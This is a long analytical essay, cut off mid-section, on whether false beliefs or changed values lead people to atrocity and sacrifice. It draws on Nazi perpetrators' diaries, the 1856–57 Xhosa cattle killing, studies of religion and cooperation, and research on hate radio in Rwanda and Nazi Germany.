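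Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, suggests in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that people who want to reduce political conflict should address perceptions of vulnerability, because the underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". If so, a propagandist could increase conflict the same way, by persuading people that their own side is the one in danger. The studies support this as a possibility, but judging a flag-burner is very different from taking part in an execution, and all the participants were American.

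### Can someone be committed to justice and blind to injustice?

Buchanan's first premise requires people's moral commitments to stay sound while their factual beliefs are false. He stated this most strongly in *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving it Is Not Enough* (Buchanan, 2021), which concerns lasting injustice in general. Some people overestimate their society's progress towards justice, and others think further progress is impossible. Buchanan argues that both mistakes can help injustice continue, even among people who firmly grasp the right principles and are strongly committed to them.

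Rainer Forst, another philosopher, doubts that their grasp can be so firm. In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, he argues that understanding justice includes being able to recognise injustice. We wouldn't say that someone understood chess if they could recite the rules but never noticed when their king was in check. Forst's own example is a person who thinks formal rights are enough for equality and ignores conditions that stop people from using those rights. This person thinks they are an egalitarian but has a mistaken idea of equality, which learning more about society wouldn't necessarily correct.

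Forst makes a similar point about pessimists. Buchanan argues that someone can understand what justice demands but wrongly believe that people are too selfish to achieve it. Forst replies that views about human nature are part of any conception of justice. Someone who thinks people are too selfish for equality will usually conclude that justice demands less, and so will not see the resulting inequality as unjust.

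Buchanan has a good reply when the facts are hidden. A juror who convicts an innocent man on forged evidence may still understand justice. Forst assumes that the injustice is clear to anyone who isn't deluded, but a regime that controls schools and newspapers can hide much of it. The reply works better for a distant supporter of the regime than for a policeman shooting a child at close range. The policeman may believe that there is a Jewish conspiracy, but he can see that the child is not waging war on anyone. If he still thinks the shooting is right, false information about world politics doesn't fully explain why.

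### The inverted moral order

Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the deportations, described Nazi Germany as having inverted morality rather than simply abolishing it. The Nazis still spoke of duty, honour and loyalty, but now took these to require murder. Eichmann was proud of having refused to make exceptions for Jews with influential friends, because he thought making them would have put his inclinations before his duty. If people came to experience killing as a duty and mercy as a temptation, their values seem to have changed, contrary to Buchanan's first premise.

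Pauer-Studer and Velleman accept that there was an inversion but deny that it affected people's most basic principles. They argue that people kept abstract ideas such as equality and respect, but misinterpreted them and misperceived the situations to which they applied them. Their clearest example is Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist who served in a killing unit on the Russian front in 1942. He wrote to his wife that the war was a Jewish war and that his comrades were fighting for the existence of the German people. Given those beliefs, he could regard the killing as self-defence. He even thought of himself as moderate, and assured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately".

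So far, Kretschmer fits Buchanan's argument very well, but his letters also describe something the argument leaves out. The sight of the dead, including women and children, troubled him. He decided this was a weakness, best cured by seeing dead people more often until it became a habit. In effect, he was teaching himself to give less weight to what happened to his victims. In the terms of the neighbour example, the lie raised *p* and *H*, and then Kretschmer set out to lower his own *C*. He might have stated the same moral principles throughout, but what he cared about, and how much, was changing.

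Buchanan could answer that the lie came first, and that without it Kretschmer would have had no reason to suppress his pity. This is plausible, and it would mean a false belief was enough to start the process. The first premise would then be true of Kretschmer when he arrived at the front, but less true with each shooting. We can't tell whether he would have recovered his pity if someone had corrected the lie a year later.

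### Beliefs as pretexts

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier objects to the second premise on different grounds. He argues that people often adopt false beliefs to justify what they already want to do. Suppose a crowd wants to loot a minority's shops and hears a rumour that members of the minority have murdered a child. The crowd welcomes the rumour because it makes the looting look like justice. If nobody had started that rumour, another would have served the same purpose. In motivated reasoning, a wish biases a belief. Mercier further claims that in cases like this one, the wish would have led to the act anyway.

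Kretschmer's letters can be read this way too. He told his wife that he could not refuse to take part in the shootings, and that the posting allowed him to support the family very well. He also wrote that the more he thought about the killing, the more he concluded it was the only way to keep the German people safe. He may have been finding reasons for something he was already doing and had other motives to continue.

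Two other men studied by Pauer-Studer and Velleman are harder for Buchanan to explain. Kremer, the anatomist who lost his professorship, was a party member but rejected the racial doctrine, and his diary expresses no hatred of Jews. Yet he spent three months at Auschwitz in 1942 and attended 14 gassings that killed more than 10,000 people. The first made him think of Dante's *Inferno*, but he soon got used to them. He picked out starving prisoners whose organs he wanted to study and asked an orderly to tell him when they would be killed. Correcting his beliefs about race would not have stopped him, because he already rejected the racial doctrine.

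The other man, Felix Landau, had belonged to Nazi organisations since he was 15. In 1941 he shot prisoners near Lvov, in what is now Ukraine. He sometimes wondered what his victims were thinking, and he found it strange that he felt no pity for them. In his diary he wrote little about a Jewish threat and much about how hard he worked and who praised him for it. When some Jewish labourers refused to work, he had twenty men shot, and noted afterwards that everything was running smoothly.

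Pauer-Studer and Velleman think that Kremer and Landau judged themselves by the standards of a job, Kremer as a doctor and scientist and Landau as a good worker. The SS doctors at Auschwitz encouraged this way of thinking by comparing the selection of prisoners for the gas chambers to triage, the sorting of the wounded in battle. Kremer knew what the selections were for, and he called Auschwitz an extermination camp in his diary. Although the comparison could be called a false belief, it drew attention away from the victims without hiding that they were being killed. Some of the guards had a simpler motive. According to Kremer, men competed to take part in the gassings for extra vodka, cigarettes, sausage and bread.

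Kremer and Landau show that people can take part in atrocities without being deceived about their victims. This limits how much of the Holocaust Buchanan's argument can explain, but it doesn't refute him, because he claims only that false beliefs can lead decent people to do such things. His defenders can also reply to Mercier that people look for a pretext when something is holding them back. If a crowd needs a story about a murdered child before it will loot, at least some of its members must have scruples that the story overcomes. Without the story, some might stay at home, so it makes a difference even though it didn't create the wish to loot. How much difference it makes depends on how easily the crowd could find another pretext, and a government with its own radio stations can supply as many as it likes.

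### How much deference, and was it enough?

The third premise is the hardest to deny as a general claim, since nobody can check most of what they believe. It is less clear whether people had to defer to the authorities on this subject. The philosopher Barbara Herman thinks Germans were responsible for their false beliefs because they had access to a richer culture that could have made them doubt what they were told. Pauer-Studer and Velleman answer that the regime's ideology left no room for the public discussion in which people usually test such ideas. Both may be right, because a person can have good books at home and nobody they can safely discuss them with.

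Many of the people who resisted by hiding Jews during the war later said they had just done the normal thing when someone needed help. They don't seem to have worked out for themselves that the racial scientists were wrong. Seeing a frightened person at the door was enough. Authorities may therefore have less influence when people can see the victim, although Landau saw his victims too. The fourth premise requires that a regime can change beliefs by controlling schools and broadcasting, and how far it can do so has to be judged from the measured effects of propaganda and schooling.

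The history of Nazi policy also suggests that the racial doctrine was not enough by itself. In May 1940, after seven years of Nazi rule, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, still hoped to send the Jews to a colony in Africa or elsewhere, and he rejected physical extermination as "un-German and impossible". By August 1941 German units in the Soviet Union were murdering whole Jewish communities, including women and children. By then the war had brought millions more Jews under German control, and repeated plans to expel them had failed. The doctrine made it seem necessary to get rid of the Jews, but the step from expulsion to murder also depended on the course of the war and the leaders' decisions.

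False beliefs are therefore not enough to produce atrocity, if "enough" means that they lead to it whatever else is going on. Kretschmer's case supports the narrower conclusion that a false belief can make killing seem justified to someone who starts out with ordinary scruples. The second and third premises hold in that narrower form. The first holds at the outset, but people's values may change as they take part, and correcting the original lie may then no longer stop them.

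## How religious beliefs move people to act

A prophecy can spread without the schools, universities and radio stations that the Nazi regime used to spread its racial doctrine. In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse, who lived in Xhosaland in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, told her family that two men long dead had spoken to her by a river. They said that people who practised witchcraft had defiled the herds, and that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the living killed all their cattle. They also forbade planting crops. About a year later most Xhosa had done as she asked, and tens of thousands were starving to death.

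Religions can change what people do by making claims about the world, by teaching people what to care about, or by tying them to a community through ritual and obligation. The cattle killing is a useful first case because the records sometimes show one of these influences affecting people without the others.

### The Xhosa cattle killing

The Xhosa had been resisting the Cape Colony for nearly eighty years. In the war of 1850–53, British troops burned their crops and captured their cattle. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease that had arrived on a Dutch ship in 1853, killed as many as 100,000 of the animals they had left. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. The Xhosa also heard rumours that the Russians had beaten the British in the Crimea, and some prophets said the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors on their way home.

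Nongqawuse and her uncle Mhlakaza took visitors to the river and showed them dark shapes in the water, which they said were the new people waiting to rise. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, was convinced and ordered his subjects to obey. Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for mid-August 1856 (Peires, 1986, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*). Nothing happened then, or in November, January or February. Each time, she and her uncle blamed the people who had kept their cattle, saying that the new herds could not rise until the old ones were all dead. The movement collapsed after a last disappointment in May 1857.

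Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, puts the losses at 400,000 cattle slaughtered and 40,000 people dead of starvation. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and also gives 40,000 deaths. The colonial government gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its African allies. Nobody counted the men who took part, but Peires estimates that they were about 85 percent of Xhosa men. In the seven worst-affected chiefdoms, he found that only about 17 percent of the men were still there in December 1857, and he assumed that most of the rest had left because they had killed their cattle.

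Colonial officials called the episode a delusion, and also claimed that the chiefs had planned it to start a war. Many Xhosa have blamed a plot by the governor, Sir George Grey. Historians now reject the claim that the chiefs were plotting a war. Peires does not think Grey literally tricked anyone, but still holds him largely responsible. Peires argues that colonial rule drove people to desperate measures and that Grey then used the famine to speed up the conquest (Kros, 2022, *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*).

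Scholars still dispute the role of lungsickness, the cattle disease. Peires considers it a necessary cause, because the first districts it struck were the first to kill their cattle, and the one chiefdom that refused entirely, high in the mountains, never caught it. The disease can't have been a sufficient cause, because the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, lost up to 90 percent of their cattle, perhaps more, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. Bradford and Qotole, in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, object that a debate about these events in a Xhosa-language newspaper of 1888 gives the disease just one sentence. The contributors wrote much more about *ubuthi*, the poison or witchcraft that people thought caused such deaths.

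These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The debate took place thirty years later, and people who believe that witchcraft causes disease will naturally talk about the witchcraft. Peires himself says that the Xhosa saw lungsickness as a punishment for wrongdoing. The disease also made the gamble look better, because a man whose herd would probably die anyway gave up less by killing it, and he was promised healthy cattle in return. He could value cattle as much as before and still kill his herd if he believed something false about how to get more.

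### Believers who doubted and rebels who refused

Peires nevertheless thinks the deepest division among the Xhosa was over values. Believers called themselves *amathamba*, the soft ones, and in Xhosa softness can mean putting duty to others before oneself. They called the unbelievers *amagogotya*, which Peires translates as the hard or stingy ones. The son of a believing chief said of his father, "I would kill him before I would kill my cattle." Many leading unbelievers had grown rich trading with the colony. One of them, Soga, sold meat that custom required him to share.

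There are two reasons for caution. Bradford and Qotole derive *amagogotya* from *igogo*, a kind of seer, so the name would mean people who refused to believe or obey a seer. If they are right, the Xhosa named the unbelievers at least partly for their disbelief rather than their selfishness. Also, a rich man had more to lose if the prophecy was false, so he might have demanded better evidence than a poor man even if both cared about the same things.

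Mjuza's case shows the difference between changed beliefs and changed values more clearly than the party names do. He had led an attack on a mission station in the last war, and British troops had shot him in the stomach. He expected his father, a famous prophet, to return from the dead. When he heard that the Russians were coming, he got ready to lead them. Probably few people wanted Nongqawuse's prophecy to be true more than he did. But he went to see her, decided she was a fake, and became one of her most effective opponents. There is no sign that his loyalties had changed, so he seems to have opposed her because of what he believed about her.

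Gxabagxaba, a wealthy councillor of King Sarhili, didn't believe the prophets, but he killed his cattle because his king ordered it and because he owed his wealth to the king's family. Duty and pressure were enough to make him act without believing the prophets, although Sarhili gave the order only because he believed them.

Many others acted under pressure. Some men slaughtered their cattle because relatives threatened them with spears. Women left husbands who kept planting, and chiefs who opposed the movement lost most of their followers to rivals who supported it. Once a claim about the world had convinced the king and a large part of the population, their authority and anger could move people who still doubted it.

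### How a false belief can outlast its failures

The prophecy had a built-in excuse, because a single surviving cow could explain why the dead had not risen. Spells that are supposed to stop bullets have similar excuses. *Why Being Wrong Can Be Right* (2017), by the economists Nathan Nunn and Raúl Sanchez de la Sierra, studies these spells in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups raid villages. A man who receives the spell must follow rules, such as avoiding particular foods or not stealing. If a bullet kills him, the survivors can conclude that he broke a rule.

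Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra also explain why a village might benefit from the mistake. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that twenty men could defend a village, and each man who fights raises the chance of holding it by 5 percentage points. Holding it is worth 100 to each of them, and the danger of fighting counts as a loss of 20 for each fighter. A selfish man would gain 5 from his own fighting and lose 20, so he hides. The others reason the same way, and they lose the village. If a spell convinces them that the loss from danger is only 2, they all fight, because 5 is more than 2. They hold the village, and each ends up with 100 − 20 = 80, even though the spell had no effect on the bullets.

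A man who believes a spell protects him underestimates his own risk, but his group benefits because frightened men do too little for one another. Villages that adopt the belief survive more often, and others copy them. This explanation fits what the researchers heard about a village whose young men drove out an armed group after an elder learned of a spell in a dream. The evidence is a case history and a model, which can't show how often such spells save a village or get its defenders killed.

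A change in values could have had the same result. If each man cared about the other nineteen a fifth as much as about himself, his fighting would be worth 5 + 19 × 5 × 0.2 = 24 to him, which is more than 20, so he would fight without the spell. As in the example of the suspected neighbour, correcting the facts would stop only the men who act on the false belief.

The Xhosa prophecy also led people to make sacrifices for the group, but it ruined the group. Excuses can keep people believing something harmful as well as something useful, at least until the harm becomes impossible to explain away, which for the Xhosa happened only after they had lost their herds.

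### Gods who watch and punish

In the Congolese case, people changed their behaviour because they misjudged a danger. Belief in a god who punishes wrongdoing could work similarly. Some researchers think this belief helped societies grow by making people treat strangers of the same faith fairly even when no human was watching.

*Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (Purzycki et al., 2016) tested the idea with 591 people in eight communities, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to villagers in Fiji. *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang et al., 2019) added a second game and more places, bringing the total to 2,228 people. The larger study includes the smaller one's data, so it is not a fully independent replication.

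In the *random allocation game*, a player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup might be for the player and the other for a stranger of the same religion in a distant village. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and rolls the die. If the die shows one colour, the coin goes into the cup the player picked, and if it shows the other, the coin goes into the other cup. Nobody else knows which cup the player picked, so cheating is easy. Honest players put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so researchers can detect cheating in a group when its average is far from 15. In the *dictator game*, players divide ten coins between two cups as they like.

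Players also answered four yes-or-no questions about whether a locally important god could see and punish what people do. Their answers gave each player a score from 0 to 1. The table compares players who scored 0 with those who scored 1, adjusting for factors such as age, family size and material insecurity. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data.

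| Who could receive the coins | Change in the odds that a coin goes to the second person (random allocation game) | Change in coins given to the second person, out of 10 (dictator game) |
|---|---|---|
| The player, or a distant believer | +26% (6 to 49) | +1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
| A local believer, or a distant one | +22% (3 to 45) | +0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
| The player, or someone of another religion | +8% (−21 to 49) | +1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
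| A distant believer, or someone of another religion | −10% (−34 to 24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

The effects are small. If the odds rose by 26 percent, a player who would have given the distant stranger 14 of the 30 coins would give about 16. The results for people of another religion were mixed. For example, the increase of 1.23 coins was clear only when the researchers also adjusted for how close players felt to the other group.

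The type of belief seems to matter. Ratings of how much the god rewards people did not predict giving. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used data from the same project to test whether people are fairer when they think their god cares about morality. They counted how many moral offences, such as hurting others, each player had listed among the things that anger the god. Players who listed more were not reliably fairer. Beliefs about the god's power to punish and, in particular, how much the god knows were generally better predictors.

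This pattern suggests that religion influenced the players more through their beliefs than through their values. If religion made people fair by teaching them to care about fairness, we might expect a god's moral concerns to matter more. Instead, the players who shared seem to have been those who thought someone was watching. But asking people what angers a god is a weak way to measure what they care about themselves. Bendixen and colleagues also suggest that offences such as murder may have little to do with dividing coins.

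The researchers also didn't assign the players their beliefs, so something else could explain both belief and sharing. Strict parents, for example, may teach their children both to share and to fear a watchful god, and the fear itself might have no effect. To test for causation, Lang and colleagues reminded some players of the punishing god, for instance by holding the game in a temple. These players treated distant believers about the same as players without a reminder did. Perhaps the labels on the cups, which mentioned religion, had already reminded everyone. Other studies have mixed results too. According to Bendixen and colleagues, one found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and donations, while another found that reminders of such punishment made the Ik of Uganda more generous to a needy stranger.

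### Pilgrims and converts

Two studies came closer to assigning religion at random. Pakistan's government allocates places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, by lottery. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer compared winners and losers among 1,605 applicants for the 2006 pilgrimage, whom they interviewed some months afterwards. All of them had wanted to go, so differences between the two groups should come from the pilgrimage and not from the kind of person who makes it.

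Pilgrims prayed and fasted more and relied less on local customs such as wearing amulets. Although the pilgrimage strengthened their attachment to Islam, they became more tolerant. They were 22 percent more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and 11 percent more likely to say that such people can live together in harmony by compromising. They were also more willing to accept education and jobs for women.

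It is hard to say whether changed beliefs or changed values were responsible, because the survey measured attitudes, which mix the two. The pilgrims didn't come back with more formal knowledge of Islam, so religious instruction is an unlikely explanation. Clingingsmith and colleagues think the main cause was meeting Muslims from all over the world, and the gains in tolerance tended to be larger among people who travelled in small parties and so probably mixed more with strangers. A man from a village in Punjab might have learned that Indonesian women pray alongside men and run businesses without bad consequences, which would be a change of belief. He might also have come to care about people he had shared a tent with, which would be a change of values.

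For *Randomizing Religion* (2021), Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan worked with an evangelical Protestant charity in the Philippines that offers very poor families fifteen weekly classes. The full course combines religious teaching with lessons on health and earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned communities to the full course, the religious part alone, the practical part alone or no course. The study included more than 6,000 households. They isolated the effect of the religious classes by comparing the full course with the practical part alone, and the religious part alone with no course.

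Six months after the classes ended, families who had received the religious teaching were more religious than the comparison groups, and their income was about 9 percent higher. They did not clearly work more hours, eat better or feel more satisfied with life, and they ranked themselves lower economically. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the classes may have raised income by increasing grit, the tendency to persist with difficult goals, though they call this analysis exploratory. After thirty months, the groups no longer differed significantly in how intensely religious they were, but more of those who had taken the religious classes called themselves Protestants and fewer called themselves Catholics.

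The trial shows that religious teaching can change people's lives, and that people may still identify with a religion after their initial enthusiasm fades. It provides less evidence about why. The classes taught that God loves and forgives people, which is a claim about the world, and also urged them to work hard and stop wasting money. A pastor led the group, and the members met every week. Random assignment separates the effect of the religious classes as a whole from other influences, but it doesn't separate the effects of the beliefs, the values and the company.

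### Do people believe their religion as they believe a bus timetable?

So far, "belief" has meant the same thing for gods as for cattle prices. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that treating the two alike is often a mistake. In *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014), and later in his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), he distinguishes factual belief from an attitude he calls *religious credence*. A factual belief guides a person all the time. Someone who believes that a bridge is down will avoid it on every day of the week. Factual beliefs are also involuntary and tend to change when evidence contradicts them.

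On his account, credence guides people mainly in settings they treat as sacred, and evidence does little to change it. People can choose to add to it, as a child adds to a game, although they take it far more seriously. It helps mark who belongs to the group, and it is tied to sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money.

One of his examples comes from Rita Astuti and Paul Harris, who asked Vezo adults in Madagascar what still works after a person dies. Most people said that the mind stops when the question followed a story about a corpse, but more said that the dead could still know or remember things when it followed a story about a family tending a tomb. The setting seemed to bring out the religious answer. Studies by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo of how ordinary people think about belief also support him, but only indirectly, since people could draw such a distinction even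 if it isn't real.

Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne reply, in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016), that many religious people clearly believe what they say. Parents have let sick children die because they trusted prayer over medicine. It's hard to see this as an attitude they confine to church. Van Leeuwen doesn't claim that religious ideas never work as factual beliefs, so such cases don't refute him, but they raise the question of how common the credences he describes are.

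Neil Levy makes a different objection in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017). He points out that many non-religious beliefs also depend on the setting. A physics student may answer an exam question about falling objects correctly and then rely on a mistaken intuition when catching a ball. Levy thinks that counterintuitive ideas are easily forgotten outside the settings that remind people of them. If so, people may believe in God in the same way they believe ordinary facts, but often fail to think of it.

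If Van Leeuwen is right about most religion, evidence against a doctrine will often fail to persuade believers, because they hold the doctrine partly to express loyalty. Changing such an attitude would resemble changing a value more than correcting a mistake. If Levy is right, a believer who forgets about God on weekdays could still drop the belief on learning that it was false.

The cattle killing fits Van Leeuwen's description of credence poorly. People acted on the prophecy in their own fields, where they stopped growing food. Many also treated it as open to evidence, travelling to the river to look or weighing reports from others who had been there. Like Mjuza, other visitors who had come prepared to believe went home firm unbelievers. Those who stayed loyal after August 1856 are harder to classify.

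### When prophecy fails

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, offers an explanation for that loyalty. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from another planet sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. Researchers secretly joined the group.

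Neither the saucer nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message saying that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began calling newspapers. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. People who had given up jobs and possessions found it painful to admit they had done so for nothing. They could reduce the pain by winning converts, because every new believer made the belief look more reasonable.

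Thomas Kelly went through newly opened archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and concluded that the central story is false. The group had been trying to win converts well before the flood was due. After the date passed, it soon broke up, and most of its members gave up the belief. The observers had also invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped cause the climactic events. Kelly argues that the researchers knew their account was wrong.

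We can't learn how people respond to a failed prophecy from a group in which some of the most encouraging members were psychologists, so the case no longer supports the idea that people usually hold a belief more firmly once it has clearly failed. Cognitive dissonance has other evidence that the archives don't affect, and some believers do carry on after a prophecy fails. Martin herself kept reporting messages from space for decades under another name.

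The Xhosa did hold on for months, but there are explanations for this that don't depend on dissonance. Given the prophecy, the excuse about surviving cattle was logically sound. A man who had killed his whole herd also had strong reason to hope, since he would probably starve if the prophecy was false, and he could still try to bring it about by making his neighbours kill their herds. One chief, Feni, opposed the killing throughout 1856 and even through the great disappointment of February 1857, but gave in that April, when lungsickness broke out in his own herd. He may have been desperate, but he can't have been avoiding the admission of an earlier mistake, because he had opposed the killing until then.

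### Telling belief from belonging

Mjuza's case is the best evidence here that belief can be decisive. He shared the believers' hopes and hatred of British rule, but one visit to the river led him to side with the unbelievers. Sarhili's visit had the opposite result and far greater consequences. Both cases fit Buchanan's premise that how people act on their commitments depends on their factual beliefs. By May 1857 the prophecy had lost its influence, but the food was still gone.

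How much of religion's influence works like this is unclear. Gxabagxaba's obedience, the pilgrims' tolerance and the Filipino converts' new label could all have come from ties to other people. The studies of punishing gods measured a particular belief but did not assign it at random, and the studies that used random assignment changed a whole way of life at once. To isolate a belief's effect, an experimenter would have to change that belief and leave the congregation, the rituals and the moral teaching as they were. This is rarely possible, because religions teach people what is true and what matters in the same sermon, among the same friends.

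## What political propaganda and schooling changed

Radio can influence people without also giving them a new congregation, and hills can keep its signal from reaching some villages. Economists have used such accidental differences in reception to measure the effects of propaganda in Rwanda and Nazi Germany. Because the broadcasts mixed false claims with contempt, these studies are better evidence of how much the broadcasts influenced people than of whether they did so by changing beliefs or values. Studies of people who grew up under a regime also have trouble separating the two, but they can follow the regime's effects for decades.

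### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu extremists had set up a popular radio station, RTLM, the year before. Its presenters claimed that Tutsis were plotting to take over the country and that killing them first was self-defence. They called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches, and made it clear that nobody would punish the killers.

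In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used differences in reception caused by hills. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, so one village may receive a station that a similar village nearby does not. He estimated reception in 1,065 villages and measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. He compared villages within the same commune (a unit of local government), adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Reception was unrelated to other measurable features of the villages, as expected if the hills had in effect assigned it by chance.

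Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 percent more people prosecuted than villages with none. The national effect was smaller because nine villages in ten had reception in less than half of their area. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the 510,000 prosecuted participants, or 10 percent, to the station. The share was 29 percent for militias and 6.5 percent for people who killed outside organised groups. Most of the effect on militias came from reception in other villages within ten kilometres, perhaps because men who had heard the broadcasts recruited their neighbours. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no clear effect, so the cause was probably RTLM's content rather than radio itself.

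The study can't separate changed beliefs from changed values. A listener might have believed the story about a Tutsi takeover, or he might have come to hate Tutsis after hearing them called cockroaches every day. He might also have learned that he could steal a neighbour's cattle without going to prison. RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, and the pattern for literacy was similar. This fits changed beliefs a little better than changed values, because people who could read had access to newspapers, many of them independent, and could compare what they heard with other reports. But places with more schooling may have differed in other ways, so this is only a hint.

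The political scientist Scott Straus thinks that radio mattered much less in the Rwandan genocide than most accounts suggest. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he reports a survey of 210 confessed and sentenced perpetrators. Of the 176 who answered a direct question about radio, about 85 percent said it had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most often, they had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person. Straus also argues that killing took place in many areas RTLM didn't reach, and that most of the killing was over before mid-May, when the most extreme broadcasts on record began.

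The records are too sparse to settle the question of timing. Of the 34 broadcasts that the international tribunal transcribed, only four are known to come from the first month, when most of the killing happened. Researchers also dispute the station's range. Straus relies on a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, while Yanagizawa-Drott puts it at 1,000 watts, based on figures from the government's broadcasting agency.

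The interviews and the village comparison conflict less than they seem to. A man whose neighbours came to fetch him could truthfully say that radio didn't lead him to kill, even if it had incited them. The minority who blamed radio had committed more violence and were more often leaders, which fits the larger effect on militias. Straus accepts that radio had "marginal and conditional effects", and repeated that conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), after Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared.

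In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) raises the separate problem that a village's radio reception may be a poor guide to what its people heard. Farmers in Zambia and Kenya carried radios into the fields. Rwandans may have done the same, and they mostly farm on slopes where reception is better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people the news.

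Danning also tested whether a village's radio reception helps predict how many of its people took part. Given two villages chosen at random, Yanagizawa-Drott's model picked the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it. Danning wrote the article as an employee of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech organisation, but the data are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

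The test is a reason to be less confident in the figure of 10 percent. It doesn't show that the broadcasts had no effect, since a real influence can add little to a prediction when villages differ in so many other ways. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, a comparison between villages would normally understate its effect. It would exaggerate the effect only if the errors in measuring reception were correlated with the violence. Danning suggests that the errors could be systematic, because the terrain may have influenced where people built their houses, but he doesn't show that this happened.

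### Nazi radio and the people who already agreed

Germany allows a different comparison, because the transmitters stayed where they were while the politics of the broadcasts changed. Radio was almost free of politics until 1929. It then favoured the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, it broadcast Nazi propaganda, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

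Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared election results in districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. They estimate that radio reduced the Nazi vote in September 1930, when the party won 18.2 percent but would have won 22.3 percent without it. By March 1933 radio was helping the Nazis, who won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 percent without it.

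If each radio subscription reached four voters, the persuasion rate was about 37 percent for the democratic broadcasts of 1930 and 10 percent for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933. The democrats weren't necessarily better propagandists, because persuading someone not to vote for a party is easier than persuading them to vote for it, and the Nazi campaign was aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Still, five weeks of Nazi broadcasts undid the effect of the previous years' broadcasts.

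Later in the 1930s, the effects of radio depended heavily on where people lived. On average, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with 22 percent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and 21 percent more deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Both effects were roughly three times as large in cities where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no pogrom, the same increase went with 45 percent fewer letters and 28 percent fewer deportations.

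Adena and colleagues use this reversal to argue against the explanation that radio changed nobody's mind and only let antisemites know they could now act without fear of punishment. In that case, radio should have had little effect in tolerant cities, but it should not have reduced denunciations there. They conclude that radio must have persuaded some people and put off others, who recognised the propaganda as false and learned something about the regime from it. This differs from the "backfire effect" that researchers have looked for, in which people react against a correction rather than against the propaganda itself.

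The propaganda worked best on people who were already inclined to accept it. This pattern is better evidence about the listeners than about whether the propaganda changed their beliefs or their values. Adena and colleagues describe it in terms of listeners' prior beliefs, but we can't infer from a fourteenth-century pogrom whether later generations inherited false stories about Jews or plain hatred. A vote or a denunciation is an act, and a letter to *Der Stürmer* expresses an attitude, so none of these outcomes shows that radio gave anyone new values.

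### A third route: what other people accept

Ten years after the genocide, the Dutch-founded organisation LaBenevolencija tried to use radio in Rwanda for the opposite purpose. Its soap opera, *New Dawn*, is about two communities whose quarrel over land ends in an attack. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Other characters explain how prejudice leads to violence and how people recover from trauma.

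In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested *New Dawn* with 480 people in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear it. The other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, her assistants brought a stereo and played four episodes to each group.

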